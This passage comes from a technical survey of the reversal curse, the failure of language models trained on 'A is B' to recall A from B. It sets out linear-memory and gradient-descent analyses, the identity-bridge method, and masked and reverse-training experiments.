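When i = j, both overlaps are between a vector and itself, so the term is 1. The other 29 terms are products of two small overlaps. Each product is about 0.001 in size with a random sign, and together they typically add up to about 0.005, so the correct score is very close to 1. Wrong descriptions score about 0.045 above or below zero, so forward recall is essentially perfect.

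The score of the correct name after the description bⱼ is

aⱼ·(Wbⱼ) = Σᵢ (aⱼ·bᵢ)(aᵢ·bⱼ).

Every dot product in this sum is between two different vectors, so all thirty terms are about 0.001 in size, and their total is typically about 0.005. The scores of the wrong names are sums of the same kind. In the table, the figure after each ± is a standard deviation, and the last row uses the transposed matrix discussed below.

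| Query and matrix | Correct answer | Wrong answers of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, W | 1 ± 0.005 | 0 ± 0.045 |
| Reverse, W | 0.001 ± 0.006 | 0 ± 0.005 |
| Reverse, Wᵀ | 1 ± 0.005 | 0 ± 0.045 |

The correct name does have a tiny advantage in the second row, because its term for i = j is (aⱼ·bⱼ)², which can't be negative and averages 0.001. If we multiply W by 10 and put the scores of all sixty tokens through a softmax, the correct forward answer has a probability of about 99.7%. In reverse, the correct name is on average only about 1% more likely than a wrong one, for example 1.68% compared with 1.67%. Even averaged over thirty facts, chance variation is larger than that, so a comparison of log-probabilities like the one Berglund and colleagues ran would be unlikely to detect the difference. Vectors with more dimensions don't help. The advantage is 1/d and the noise is about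 √n/d, so their ratio depends only on the number of facts. The advantage also disappears if each token has separate, unrelated vectors for its roles as input and output, as in many language models.

So this model recalls one-to-one facts almost perfectly in the forward direction but is at chance in reverse, in both probability and accuracy. The result is the same if descriptions come first in training, because the calculation is the same for both orders. With a line, the plug-in answer still identified the right name, but here the plug-in answer Wbⱼ contains almost no information about that name. Wbⱼ is a mixture of descriptions, each weighted by a small accidental overlap, and the highest-scoring token is usually another description.

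A matrix of this size can hold far more than thirty facts. Barnfield and colleagues proved that, for random vectors like these, the largest number of facts n that any matrix can recall perfectly satisfies d² = 2n log n when the number of dimensions d is large. For 1,000 dimensions, n is about 46,000. The plain sum of outer products holds fewer. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found that the best matrix does better by raising each correct score only just above the highest competing score. With 46,000 facts, a description can no longer be orthogonal to every name, but its overlaps with the names are accidental. In the plain sum, they add noise without making the right name stand out.

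### The same matrix, transposed

The information needed to answer the reverse query is in W all the same. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, and turns each bᵢaᵢᵀ into aᵢbᵢᵀ. Therefore

Wᵀbⱼ = aⱼ + Σ (bᵢ·bⱼ)aᵢ, with the sum running over i ≠ j.

The first term is the correct name, a vector of length 1, and the rest is an error vector of length about 0.17. The correct name's score, aⱼ·(Wᵀbⱼ), equals the forward score, bⱼ·(Waⱼ), so the association is as strong backwards as forwards if the backward calculation uses the transpose.

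The forward scores form a grid, with a column for each name and a row for each description. A forward query finds the highest score in a column, and recall by the transpose finds the highest score in a row. Running a forward query from every name also fills in the row without a transpose, which is much like what Gemini did.

The transpose also connects this model to the older problem of using a fitted line backwards. If all the vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, reverse regression from descriptions to names, started from zero, gives Wᵀ. Inverting W as far as possible also gives Wᵀ, so the two methods that statisticians argued about give the same result. Plug-in reversal, however, returns zero.

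A transformer has no step that multiplies by the transpose to answer a question. It puts the description through the same forward computation it would use for a name. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes memories like W as storing content, called values, under addresses, called keys. It compares keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but does not contain the text about it. In the reversal curse, names are the keys and descriptions are the values, so a reverse query supplies a value where the memory needs a key. The failure is then one of access, and chance-level reverse recall does not show that the weights lack the information.

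### A memory that works both ways

*Adaptive bidirectional associative memories* (Kosko, 1987) proposed a network that does use the transpose. It has two groups of on-or-off units, connected by a matrix M that is a sum of outer products. A pattern on the first group passes through M, and each unit in the second group switches on if its total input is positive and off if negative. The resulting pattern passes back through Mᵀ to the first group, and the process repeats until neither pattern changes.

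One of his examples stores two pairs, 101010 with 1100 and 111000 with 1010. He replaces each 0 with −1 when storing them. Sending 1100 back through the transpose gives the six totals 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, so the first, third and fifth units switch on and the network recovers 101010. The network can also correct errors. The input 011000, one digit away from 111000, leads to 1010, which leads back to 111000.

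Kosko proved that the process settles for any matrix M, though not necessarily on the right pair. A later review, *Bidirectional Associative Memories* (Kosko, 2021), explains that running M both ways in effect creates one large symmetric matrix, with M and Mᵀ in opposite corners and zeros in the other two blocks. For the three facts above, this matrix is the six-by-six table with the missing reverse block filled in.

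The outer-product rule learns nothing extra to allow recall in reverse. The same stored matrix has a reversal curse only if signals cannot also go backwards. But this is a property of a single matrix, and the review reports that running an ordinary deep classifier in reverse produces only noise. Kosko's solution for deep networks is to train them in both directions. The single-matrix result therefore does not imply that anyone could read reversed facts out of a language model by transposing all its matrices.

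### Forcing the matrix to be symmetric

A remedy that looks simpler is to keep running the computation forwards but require W to equal its own transpose. Whenever training raised the score of B after A, it would then raise the score of A after B by the same amount. This would fill in the reverse block and eliminate the reversal curse for the thirty facts.

Unfortunately, a symmetric matrix would also erase the difference between facts that can be reversed and everything else a language model learns about word order. Zhu and colleagues raise this problem for a symmetric loss function, which might teach a model trained on "John is tall" to produce "tall is John". Since "York" often follows "New", a symmetric matrix would also give "New" a high score after "York". Many names can come before "tall", and they would all compete after it with words like "building" that actually belong there.

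Even a reversible fact usually needs the inverse relation when stated in the other direction. After training on "Tom is the parent of John", a matrix that only swapped the names would make John the parent of Tom. Zhu and colleagues consider imposing a constraint only on suitable pairs of relations, but judge this extremely hard to do by hand for even one pair in a general language model, which would need it for a great many. Kosko's network avoids the difficulty because it stores only pairs that are meant to work both ways.

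### What the model assumes

The linear memory uses one matrix to store one relation. A real prompt also contains words such as "is the director of", and the right answer depends on those words. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) points out that recall from a sequence also requires attention weights that combine the subject with the relation, which a single stored matrix leaves out. Without attention, the linear memory cannot use a fact in the prompt, so it does not explain why in-context reversal works.

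The explanation can still hold when the input includes a relation. Suppose the input is the entity's vector plus a vector r for a word like "director", which appears in both the training sentences and the reverse questions. Every reverse query then overlaps with every training input by about r·r, so training does change the output. But the change is the same whichever description appears in the question, so it doesn't help identify the right name. A specific overlap between a description and its own name would help. If their dot product were 0.5, the correct name would score about 0.25 in reverse. An invented celebrity has no obvious reason to have such an overlap, although a real one might.

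Entities are also single tokens here, whereas "Daphne Barrington" is several, and the number of tokens can make a large difference. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on forward facts together with statements that relate each person to themselves, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then reversed the facts with nearly 100% accuracy when names were one-token numbers, but with only 10% accuracy when names were three tokens long.

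Finally, the vectors are fixed and nearly orthogonal. Nichani and colleagues defend fixed vectors by arguing that a whole network shares its embeddings, so one memory inside it cannot adjust them for its own task. Near-orthogonality is harder to justify. The formula from Irie and colleagues holds for every linear layer in a deep network, and ROME, a method for editing single facts in trained transformers, applies similar algebra to one such layer. But earlier layers compute the inputs to these layers, and those inputs change during training. The inputs for a name and its description might overlap even if their embeddings do not.

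## Following gradient descent in bilinear models and one-layer transformers

Training a linear memory on forward facts leaves the reverse entries empty, although the same matrix could hold both directions. So the reversal curse can't be due to a lack of expressivity, which is the range of functions a model could compute with some setting of its weights. The same is true for the 24-layer transformer that Zhu and colleagues trained, which learned 140 facts in both orders but failed to reverse another 60. To explain this failure, we have to follow the training dynamics, or how gradient descent changes the weights step by step.

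The linear memory leaves open whether small changes to the reverse scores could add up to reverse recall. When token vectors are only nearly orthogonal, every training step changes these scores slightly, and training with cross-entropy can go on indefinitely because the loss never reaches zero.

### All pairs but one

Zhu and colleagues answer this for a bilinear model, which gives the token y after the token x the score

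xᵀΘy,

where Θ is a matrix of weights with d rows and d columns. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is the linear memory again, with Θ as the transpose of W.

The vocabulary has m tokens. Each token has a fixed random vector of d numbers, with a length of about 1. Among the tokens are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), such as an author and a book. The model trains on both orders of every pair except the first, where it sees only x₁ followed by y₁. The training loss is the average over these 2n − 1 sequences:

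L(Θ) = (1/(2n − 1)) × [Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + Σ −log p(xᵢ | yᵢ)],

where the first sum covers all the pairs and the second leaves out pair 1. The reversal loss measures the missing direction:

L_rev(Θ) = −log p(x₁ | y₁).

Theorem 1 concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Choose any ε and δ between 0 and 1. If the starting weights are small and d is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

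L_rev(Θ_t) / L_rev(Θ₀) ≥ (L(Θ_t) / L(Θ₀))^ε at every time t.

When the training loss shrinks by some factor, the reversal loss shrinks by at most that factor raised to the small power ε. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value, the reversal loss is still at least 0.001^0.01, or about 93%, of its starting value. For the bound to drop to one half, the training loss would have to fall by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

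Theorem 2 restates this as a threshold. For any training loss c, however small, and any reversal loss C below log(m/2), the reversal loss is still above C when the training loss first reaches c, provided d is large enough. A loss of log(m/2) corresponds to a probability of 2/m, so the theorem can guarantee only that the right answer's probability stays below about twice that of a uniform guess.

### The conditions on size and starting point

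The theorems allow two kinds of starting point. The entries of Θ₀ can be random with a standard deviation of at most 1/(100 ln(64m²/δ)), which is about 0.0008 for 20 tokens and δ = 0.1. Θ₀ can also be any matrix that gives each correct answer a probability between 1/(2m) and 2/m. Zhu and colleagues present this second option as fine-tuning a model that has already learned the concept of reversal. In a bilinear model, this can only mean that the matrix already stores other facts in both directions.

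The condition on dimension is much harder to meet:

d ≥ 10⁶ n⁴ m² log⁴(2m) log(64m²n²/δ) / ε².

With ten pairs, 20 tokens, and ε = δ = 0.1, the dimension d has to be about 10¹⁸. Theorem 2 requires an even larger d if the target loss is small. For example, d has to be about 2 × 10¹⁹ to guarantee a reversal loss above 2 when the training loss reaches 0.01. Token vectors in real language models have thousands of dimensions.

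These numbers come from worst-case inequalities, so they are sufficient but may be far from necessary. Zhu and colleagues report that a dimension on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size was enough in their experiments. Still, the theorems guarantee nothing about a model of realistic size, although the reason the reversal loss changes so slowly does carry over.

### Why the reversal loss barely moves

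For a training pair with input x and answer y, the gradient of the loss is

−x(y − ȳ)ᵀ,

where ȳ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them after x. As in the linear memory, every update is an outer product, here with the input on the left. The gradient of the reversal loss has the same form, with y₁ on the left.

Under gradient flow, the reversal loss falls at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient and the training loss gradient, called the gradient overlap. The inner product of two outer products uvᵀ and pqᵀ is (u·p)(v·q). Since y₁ is never an input in training, every term in the overlap contains the dot product of y₁ with some other token, which is typically about 1/√d. The training loss falls at a rate equal to the squared norm of its own gradient, which is not reduced by this small factor.

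The proof turns this difference into two bounds. Let K = 8(2n − 1)log²(2m) and s = L(Θ₀)t/K, so that s grows in proportion to training time. Then

L(Θ_t) ≤ L(Θ₀)/(1 + s) and L_rev(Θ_t) ≥ L_rev(Θ₀)/(1 + s)^ε.

Combining the two gives Theorem 1. The small changes accumulate, but the training gradient shrinks as the model learns the facts, so further training adds less and less. A large d keeps the total small until the training loss is extremely low.

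Zhu and colleagues trace the failure to what they call weight asymmetry, meaning that training can raise the weight from A to B without raising the weight from B to A. They use "weight" for the score a model gives one token when it follows another, so the term also applies to networks that have no single entry for each pair of tokens.

### A transformer with one layer

The bilinear model has no tokens for relations, so Zhu and colleagues use a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for inverse relations. Some pairs appear in training in both orders and others in only one.

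They multiply the model's weight matrices together to get two tables with a row and a column for every token. One table, Z, controls attention, and the other, Y, determines the scores. Both start at zero. Before the answer, the sentence contains an entity and an arrow. Attention in this model works from the last token and excludes that token itself, so it has only the entity to look at, whatever Z is. The probability of the next token x is then

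p(x | x₁, x₂) = exp(Y(x₁, x)) / Σ exp(Y(x₁, x′)),

where x₁ is the entity, x₂ is the arrow, and the sum runs over all M tokens x′ in the vocabulary.

A training step on a sentence that begins with x₁ changes only row x₁ of Y. If the same answer always follows x₁, that answer's score grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, and its probability approaches 1. An entity that never comes first in training keeps a row of zeros, so the right answer to the reverse query has a probability of exactly 1/M, however long training lasts. This is Theorem 3, which assumes a vocabulary much larger than 100, a learning rate below 1 but not too small, and training on one sentence at a time.

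The result does not require an enormous dimension, because one-hot tokens do not overlap. But in this setting the transformer reduces to the six-by-six table for the three celebrities, with more rows. After a reverse query, this model is also as likely to output an arrow as a name, which is a cruder failure than that of real language models.

Attention does matter if the relation takes two tokens, as in "A R₁ R₂ B", where R₁R₂ might mean "is the friend of". The model can then attend to A or to R₁. Drawing on earlier work, Zhu and colleagues argue that attention shifts to the distinctive A and away from R₁, which appears in every sentence. The reverse probability is again at most 1/M. This proof is more approximate because they assume that attention changes much more slowly than Y, and they apply gradient steps to a combination of the two tables that training does not adjust directly.

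### From A to B to C

Zhu and colleagues apply the same method to a different inference. They train the model on "A → B" and "B → C", then ask for the indirect conclusion "A ⇝ C". By Theorem 4, both direct steps reach probabilities close to 1, while the probability of C after "A ⇝" stays at or below 1/M. They call this intransitivity and argue that it explains why chain-of-thought helps, because a model that first writes B can reach C through two forward queries.

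For the one-layer model, this reading seems wrong. The formula for its predictions does not contain x₂, so it must give the same answer after "A →" as after "A ⇝". If it has learned to answer B to the first, no setting of the weights can make it answer C to the second. The model therefore fails because of limited expressivity, the kind of explanation that the analysis of training was meant to avoid. This objection does not apply to the reversal theorem, because nothing else occupies the row for B, so that row could contain A.

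The experiment on a deeper network is better evidence. A 24-layer transformer, which can tell the arrows apart, was trained on 140 complete triples and 60 that lacked the indirect statement. It learned all 540 training sentences nearly perfectly, but on the 60 missing conclusions it did no better than a uniformly random guess.

The failure disappeared when entities in the same triple shared a token. Zhu and colleagues replaced each single-token entity with two tokens, a letter for its role and a number for its triple, such as "A 7", "B 7" and "C 7". The network could then work out unseen conclusions from the pattern. So the failure depends on the assumption that entities are unrelated, at least for indirect conclusions.

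### Reversal in deeper networks

The reversal experiments used the same architecture, with 12 attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 800 tokens. The 140 two-way and 60 one-way facts gave 340 training sentences. Over 3,000 passes through this data, the probability of the right answer rose close to 1 for the training sentences but stayed the same or fell for the reversals of the 60 one-way facts. The results are averages over ten random starts.

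Zhu and colleagues then tried 12 and 48 layers, vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, entities of one to three tokens, and three ways of encoding word order. They also tried both trained and fixed token vectors, and gave the vectors far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. Reversal failed every time, though the smallest vocabulary left only one fact to test, so that result means little by itself. The trained vectors of different entities were still nearly orthogonal, which supports the assumption behind the bilinear theorems.

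They also trained networks on seven-token sentences of the form "A R B ⇔ B R⁻¹ A", in which the reversed fact follows the original. The networks predicted the last token correctly for new combinations of familiar entities. That token is also the first token of the sentence, so the networks only had to copy it. This fits the in-context results for GPT-3, since copying needs no stored association between A and B.

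The experiments show that the failure does not depend on using a single layer or an extremely large dimension. The proof still does not cover deep networks, and some deeper models learn inversion.

### One matrix or two

In a real transformer, an attention layer multiplies by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. The one-layer proof by Zhu and colleagues leaves a gap here because it replaces the two matrices with their product. Theorists often do this, since the product can compute exactly the same functions, but *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the replacement can change what the model learns.

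The task is to infer one attribute from another. If people who live in Paris speak French, a model that learns only that Raul lives in Paris might still predict that he speaks French. The dataset has 80 people in 20 groups of four, and everyone in a group shares a fact, such as a city, and an implication, such as a language. Training includes the fact for everyone but the implication for only one person in each group. A one-layer model with separate value and output matrices and one with a single combined matrix both learned the training data perfectly, but only the model with separate matrices inferred the other 60 implications.

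The two models are equally expressive, so the difference must come from implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to pick one particular solution among many that fit the training data. Once the model gets every training example right, the loss can always fall further if the weights grow, so they never settle. Their relative sizes can settle, however. To describe these, let the margin be the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Huang and colleagues show that training heads towards solutions of a max-margin problem:

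make the matrix as small as possible, while keeping every training margin at least 1.

What counts as small depends on which matrices gradient descent adjusts. If it adjusts the combined matrix, size means the sum of the squared entries, but if it adjusts the two factors, size means the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the combined matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm appears because training keeps the squared entries of the two factors small, and the smallest possible sum of those squares for a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm.

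A two-by-two example is enough to see the effect. Suppose the model knows that Maria lives in Paris and speaks French, but only that Raul lives in Paris. Fix the three known scores at 1 and let g be the unknown one:

| Answer | Maria | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | g |

The sum of squares is 3 + g², which is smallest when g is 0. Training the combined matrix therefore leaves Raul's language blank. For g between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is

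√(4 + (1 − g)²),

which is smallest when g is 1. The two columns are then the same, so a single outer product can produce the whole table. Training two factors favours reusing a pattern over storing an exception to it.

The full problem also includes wrong answers and words for relations. Huang and colleagues prove that with two factors, the margin on a missing implication is at least the smaller of 1 and √(m_train/m_test), where each group has m_train people with a known implication and m_test without. If one person has a known implication and three do not, the bound is 0.58. With a combined matrix, the margin over other implications is zero. The combined-matrix model fails even if attention is also trained, because its test loss never falls below the logarithm of the number of possible implications, which is about 3.0 for 20 of them.

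This bias can also lead models to unsound conclusions. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned five pretrained language models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on facts about invented people. They measured where each model ranked the right answer among ten candidates, counting the top place as 0, so guessing would average 4.5. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language. Most of the models therefore learned associations based only on a few coincidences in the training data.

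### Reversal with two matrices

Ma and colleagues repeated the one-layer analysis with separate factors and found that the reversal curse is not just an artefact of combining the matrices in the proof.

The model represents each entity as a one-hot vector and its attention always weights the entity and the relation equally. It is trained only on N forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob". By Theorem 3.3, if there are at least two facts and the max-margin problem has a unique solution, the margin on reverse queries is zero, so when the query is Bob's wife, Alice's score is exactly the same as every other wife's. This matches the strict definition of the reversal curse.

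The reason is visible in another small table, which leaves out the relation:

| Answer | After Alice | After Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | g |
| Bob | 1 | 0 |

Here the nuclear norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is 0. Filling in Raul's language required no extra pattern because Maria's column already contained the one it needed. In this table, the rest of Bob's column is empty, so a reverse entry would be an extra pattern to store, and nothing in training favors storing it.

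Theorem 3.3 does not cover training sets in which other couples appear in both orders. In the simplified picture, each of those couples has its own rows and columns, so they don't help the model learn Alice's entry. The experiments on 24-layer transformers with separate value and output matrices support this: training on 140 facts in both orders didn't help the networks reverse the other 60.

### Adding the identity bridge

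If an empty column is the problem, one could fill it with something other than the missing fact. Ma and colleagues add what they call identity bridge data, statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Earlier work had used such data for two-step reasoning. The zeros on the diagonal of the table then become ones, which makes it the same as the table for Maria and Raul with the two rows swapped. This changes the best value of g:

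| Reverse entry g | Nuclear norm, forward facts only | Nuclear norm with identity data | Sum of squares with identity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.06 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With identity data, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm has a reverse entry of 1. With a single combined matrix, minimizing the sum of squares would still make that entry 0. Theorem 3.4 confirms the nuclear-norm pattern for the full problem. After training on forward facts and identity data, the right answer to every reverse query has a positive margin over all other entities.

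However, the filled entry is not sufficient by itself. "Bob" now raises the scores of both Alice and Bob, and the identity statements require Bob to score higher when the question is Bob's name. The relation vectors therefore have to raise Alice's score above Bob's when the question is about his wife. Ma and colleagues set the vector for "wife" to exactly minus the vector for "husband", and the vector for "name" to zero. In training, "husband" has to shift the answer from Alice to Bob, so its negative shifts the answer from Bob to Alice. If "wife" instead had an unrelated vector with no effect on the scores, the model would answer "Bob", just as it does when asked for Bob's name.

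They defend this choice by pointing to word embeddings, where relations often correspond to directions. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Pretraining may well give inverse relations somewhat opposite vectors, but making them exactly opposite is a much stronger assumption, which builds in from the start that "wife" is the inverse of "husband".

### Success rates on small and pretrained models

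Ma and colleagues first trained a one-layer model on ten pairs, with these vectors built in. Without the identity data, the correct reverse answers ranked about where they had before training. When the data was included, the model answered all the reverse queries correctly. The trained weights also had the structure the theorems predict.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 100 randomly matched husbands and wives, and separately on 100 parents and children. After training on forward facts alone, its accuracy on reversed facts stayed around zero. Adding plain statements like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. When asked for Bob's wife, the model eventually answered "Bob" about 60% of the time, which is the error we would expect if "wife" does not act as the opposite of "husband".

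A different wording worked better. For each couple, the training data now contained questions and answers equivalent to these three statements:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

With six copies of the first statement, reverse accuracy rose to nearly 50% on both tasks. The result was sensitive to weight decay, with accuracy ranging from 12% to 55% across the seven values tested. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step and so favours a small nuclear norm. The researchers also kept all statements about one couple in the same training batch.

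The model still sometimes gave the wrong answer "Bob". The second statement can teach it to copy whichever name comes after "wife of". It learned this shortcut within a few steps, long before it learned to reverse anything. The copying error dropped to about 10% within 200 steps, then slowly rose again.

### Teaching reversal or supplying the answer

Ma and colleagues describe the identity bridge as breaking the reversal curse without training on reversed data. No training sentence gives Bob first and asks for Alice, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is still informative because it states that, for this couple, "wife" undoes "husband". Anyone who also knows that Alice's husband is Bob can substitute his name and conclude that Bob's wife is Alice.

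In Chaudhry and colleagues' terms, the test is then no longer a strict reversal, because the model can reach the answer by combining other training facts. The statement also makes Alice a prediction target after the word "wife". Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reverse recall depends on training that makes the first-named entity a target.

A model that had learned reversal as a rule should be able to apply it to a new couple after seeing only "Alice's husband is Bob". In this experiment, every test couple had its own extra statements. Whoever prepares the data must therefore know the inverse of each relation and write it out for each fact, which is nearly as much work as writing the reversed fact.

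The method is best seen as adding a signal that amounts to reversal. In the theory, the signal is the opposite vectors for "husband" and "wife", and in the Llama experiment it is the second statement. The experiment is still evidence against some researchers' view that the curse is an inherent limit of models that predict text from left to right. Such a model got half of the reverse queries right without ever seeing the facts in reverse order. So the wording of the data matters, as well as the order of the names.

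### What each proof assumes

The three papers share authors, and the later two use the same mathematical method, so they don't independently confirm one another. Their proofs make different assumptions, and the experiments relax only some of them.

| Result | Main assumptions | What the experiments relax |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, bilinear model | Fixed random vectors, enormous dimension, starting weights that do not favour the right answers, one-token inputs | Trained vectors of ordinary size, up to 48 layers, entities of up to three tokens |
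| Zhu and colleagues, one-layer transformer | One-hot tokens, starting weights of zero, combined value and output matrix, no influence of the relation on the answer | Separate matrices, attention that can use the relation, many layers |
| Huang and colleagues, two factors | One-hot tokens, fixed equal attention, groups of equal size | Five pretrained models with learned vectors and attention |
| Ma and colleagues, reversal and identity bridge | One-hot entities, exactly opposite vectors for inverse relations, fixed equal attention, a single best solution | A pretrained model with learned vectors and attention, but only with reworded data and about 50% success |

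The proofs for two factors also share a gap. They describe the best solution of the max-margin problem, but Huang and colleagues prove only that training heads towards points that meet the standard conditions for an optimum. Because the problem is not convex in the two factors, such points need not be the best solution. Earlier work showed that training does reach the best solution when there are only two possible answers, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that the same is true for more than two under mild assumptions. The small model with ten pairs did end up close to the predicted solution, but this is a single experiment, so the gap remains even for a one-layer network.

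## Testing the account by changing what the model is trained to predict

In a linear memory, each training step adds the current error times the input to the weights. The score of A after B can therefore rise only if B is in the input when A is the target. Left-to-right training on "A is B" never meets this condition, which suggests testing the account by keeping the facts the same but changing the task so that the model sometimes has to predict A from B. If each direction needs its own fit, as in regression, this change should produce reverse recall, while training that presents A and B together but never makes A a target should not.

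The account also applies to the forward direction. It predicts that a model will fail the forward query if it has seen "A is B" thousands of times but was never trained to predict B.

The usual way to change the task is masked language modelling, which hides some of the tokens in a sentence and trains the model to predict them. These models have bidirectional attention, so they can use the tokens on both sides of a hidden token to predict it. Masked training therefore changes both which tokens the model can use and which it has to predict. According to the account, the extra context helps only because it puts B in the input when A is the target.

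### BERT's 99%

Wu and colleagues report that BERT, a masked language model released in 2018, does not suffer from the reversal curse. They started with the thirty description-first facts that Berglund and colleagues invented, each worded in thirty ways. They replaced the correct name in half of these 900 sentences with one of thirty new names made up by ChatGPT. They prepared name-first facts about other people in the same way, then trained a version of BERT with 110 million parameters to label each of the 1,800 sentences as true or false. The 2,400 test sentences used new wordings in both orders, and half had a false name. BERT was right about 99% of the time on sentences in the order opposite to training, while GPT-3 and Llama 3 scored close to zero on reverse queries.

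The two scores measure different abilities. GPT-3 and Llama 3 had to produce the missing name or description, but BERT judged sentences that already contained both. BERT would score 50% by guessing at random. BERT could also check a reversed sentence by starting from the name and recalling the fact in its original direction. The multiple-choice test by Calderon and colleagues has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not completely fair".

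The way they built the false sentences weakens the result further. Every false sentence contains a name from ChatGPT, while every true sentence contains one of the original names. A classifier could therefore score 100% in either order by learning which names belong to which list and ignoring the descriptions. Wu and colleagues found a similar shortcut in another experiment in the same paper, where BERT tended to label any sentence with an unfamiliar name as false. A fairer test would have made the false sentences by swapping names among the thirty real facts.

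BERT's fine-tuning also never required it to predict a name, so this experiment doesn't test whether reverse recall depends on training the model to predict the first entity.

### Same network, different objective

By then, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had reported better tests. It used GLM, a family of models that can train on either next-token prediction or blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model regenerates a hidden stretch of text one token at a time while seeing the text on both sides. The researchers fine-tuned GLM on the invented celebrities with the name first, then gave it the description and asked for the name. With next-token prediction, both sizes of GLM scored 0%. With blank infilling, the smaller model scored 88% and the larger 74%. A similar method raised Llama models from 0% to about 70%.

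Neither method worked when the description came before the name in training, so that the model had to produce the description in the reverse test. Llama gave the right description a higher probability but still rarely produced it exactly. Lv and colleagues suggest that models learn from pretraining that one person can have many correct descriptions.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but trained models on each document both forwards and backwards. In a test with made-up entities, ordinary training gave 0% reverse recall. Reversing the order of the words gave 95.8% for two-word names but only 2% for five-word names. Keeping each name intact while reversing everything else gave 100% for both.

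The experiment with invented biographies shows how closely recall follows the training target. Reversing the text word by word puts a person's last name right after the facts about them. A model trained this way could produce the last name from those facts 99.3% of the time, but never the full name. Reversal that keeps names intact puts the first name right after the facts, followed by the last name. A model trained this way could produce the full name 99% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. The models could recall little beyond what they had been trained to produce right after the facts.

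Bidirectional attention alone does not enable a model to reverse facts. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained a masked model with a fixed share of the tokens hidden, and it answered 21% of forward queries and 22% of reverse ones. When the share varied at random between 0 and 100%, the model answered every query in both directions. One reason they give is that a fixed rate may rarely or never hide a whole name. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, as in BERT, a two-token name is fully hidden about 2% of the time and a three-token name about 0.3% of the time. If the rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, these chances rise to one in three and one in four. When part of a name is visible, the model can use it to predict the rest and depends less on the description.

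Left-to-right models can benefit from training on text with blanks without any change to their architecture. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, put a copy of the text with some words blanked out in the prompt, then trained the model to write out the full text. They scored each answer by the share of the correct words it contained. On name-first facts, ordinary fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter Llama gave a reverse score of 0, and adding paraphrases in the same order raised it only to 0.004. Masked fine-tuning without paraphrases gave 0.949. It also worked on the description-first facts where blank infilling had failed, scoring 0.923, although this measure is more lenient than an exact match.

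Most of these successes are not very surprising, because almost any theory predicts that a model rewarded for producing A given B will learn to do so. The experiments that remove that reward and change nothing else are more informative.

### Never hiding the first entity

Coda-Forno and colleagues did this on several of their four benchmarks:

- *Simple Reversal*, from Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Every fact is three tokens long. Of the 40,000 possible sentences, training leaves out only the reversals of 200 facts.
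- *Nonsense Entities* has 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Training includes the reverse of 40% of the forward sentences.
- *Fictional Celebrity* uses the invented people from Berglund and colleagues.
- *Semantic Structure* is a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names, in which "gruds" might be a type of "abmes" in the way that dogs are a type of mammal.

The experiments on Simple Reversal used small models trained from scratch. Those on the other benchmarks fine-tuned a larger BERT with masked language modelling and Google's Gemma 3, a left-to-right model with four billion parameters, with the method from Pan and colleagues. Ordinary next-token prediction gave reverse accuracy near zero on all four benchmarks, even though the training data for Simple Reversal included almost every other fact in both orders. Both kinds of masked training did better.

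They then repeated the masked training without ever hiding the first entity, A. The relation and B could still be blank. This test was well defined on three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Masked language model | Left-to-right model with masking | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

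The first two columns compare different networks on two of the benchmarks, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the objectives. The last column matters most because it shows that a model with bidirectional attention could not recall A from B, even though it saw A and B together throughout training.

The result for the left-to-right model also makes the condition more precise, because it shows that training must require the model to infer A from B, not just to predict A. This model always writes out the full sentence after the copy with blanks, so it has to predict A even when A is never hidden. But when A isn't hidden, the model can copy it from the prompt. Once it has learned to copy, its error on A is close to zero, and an update proportional to the error stores almost nothing.

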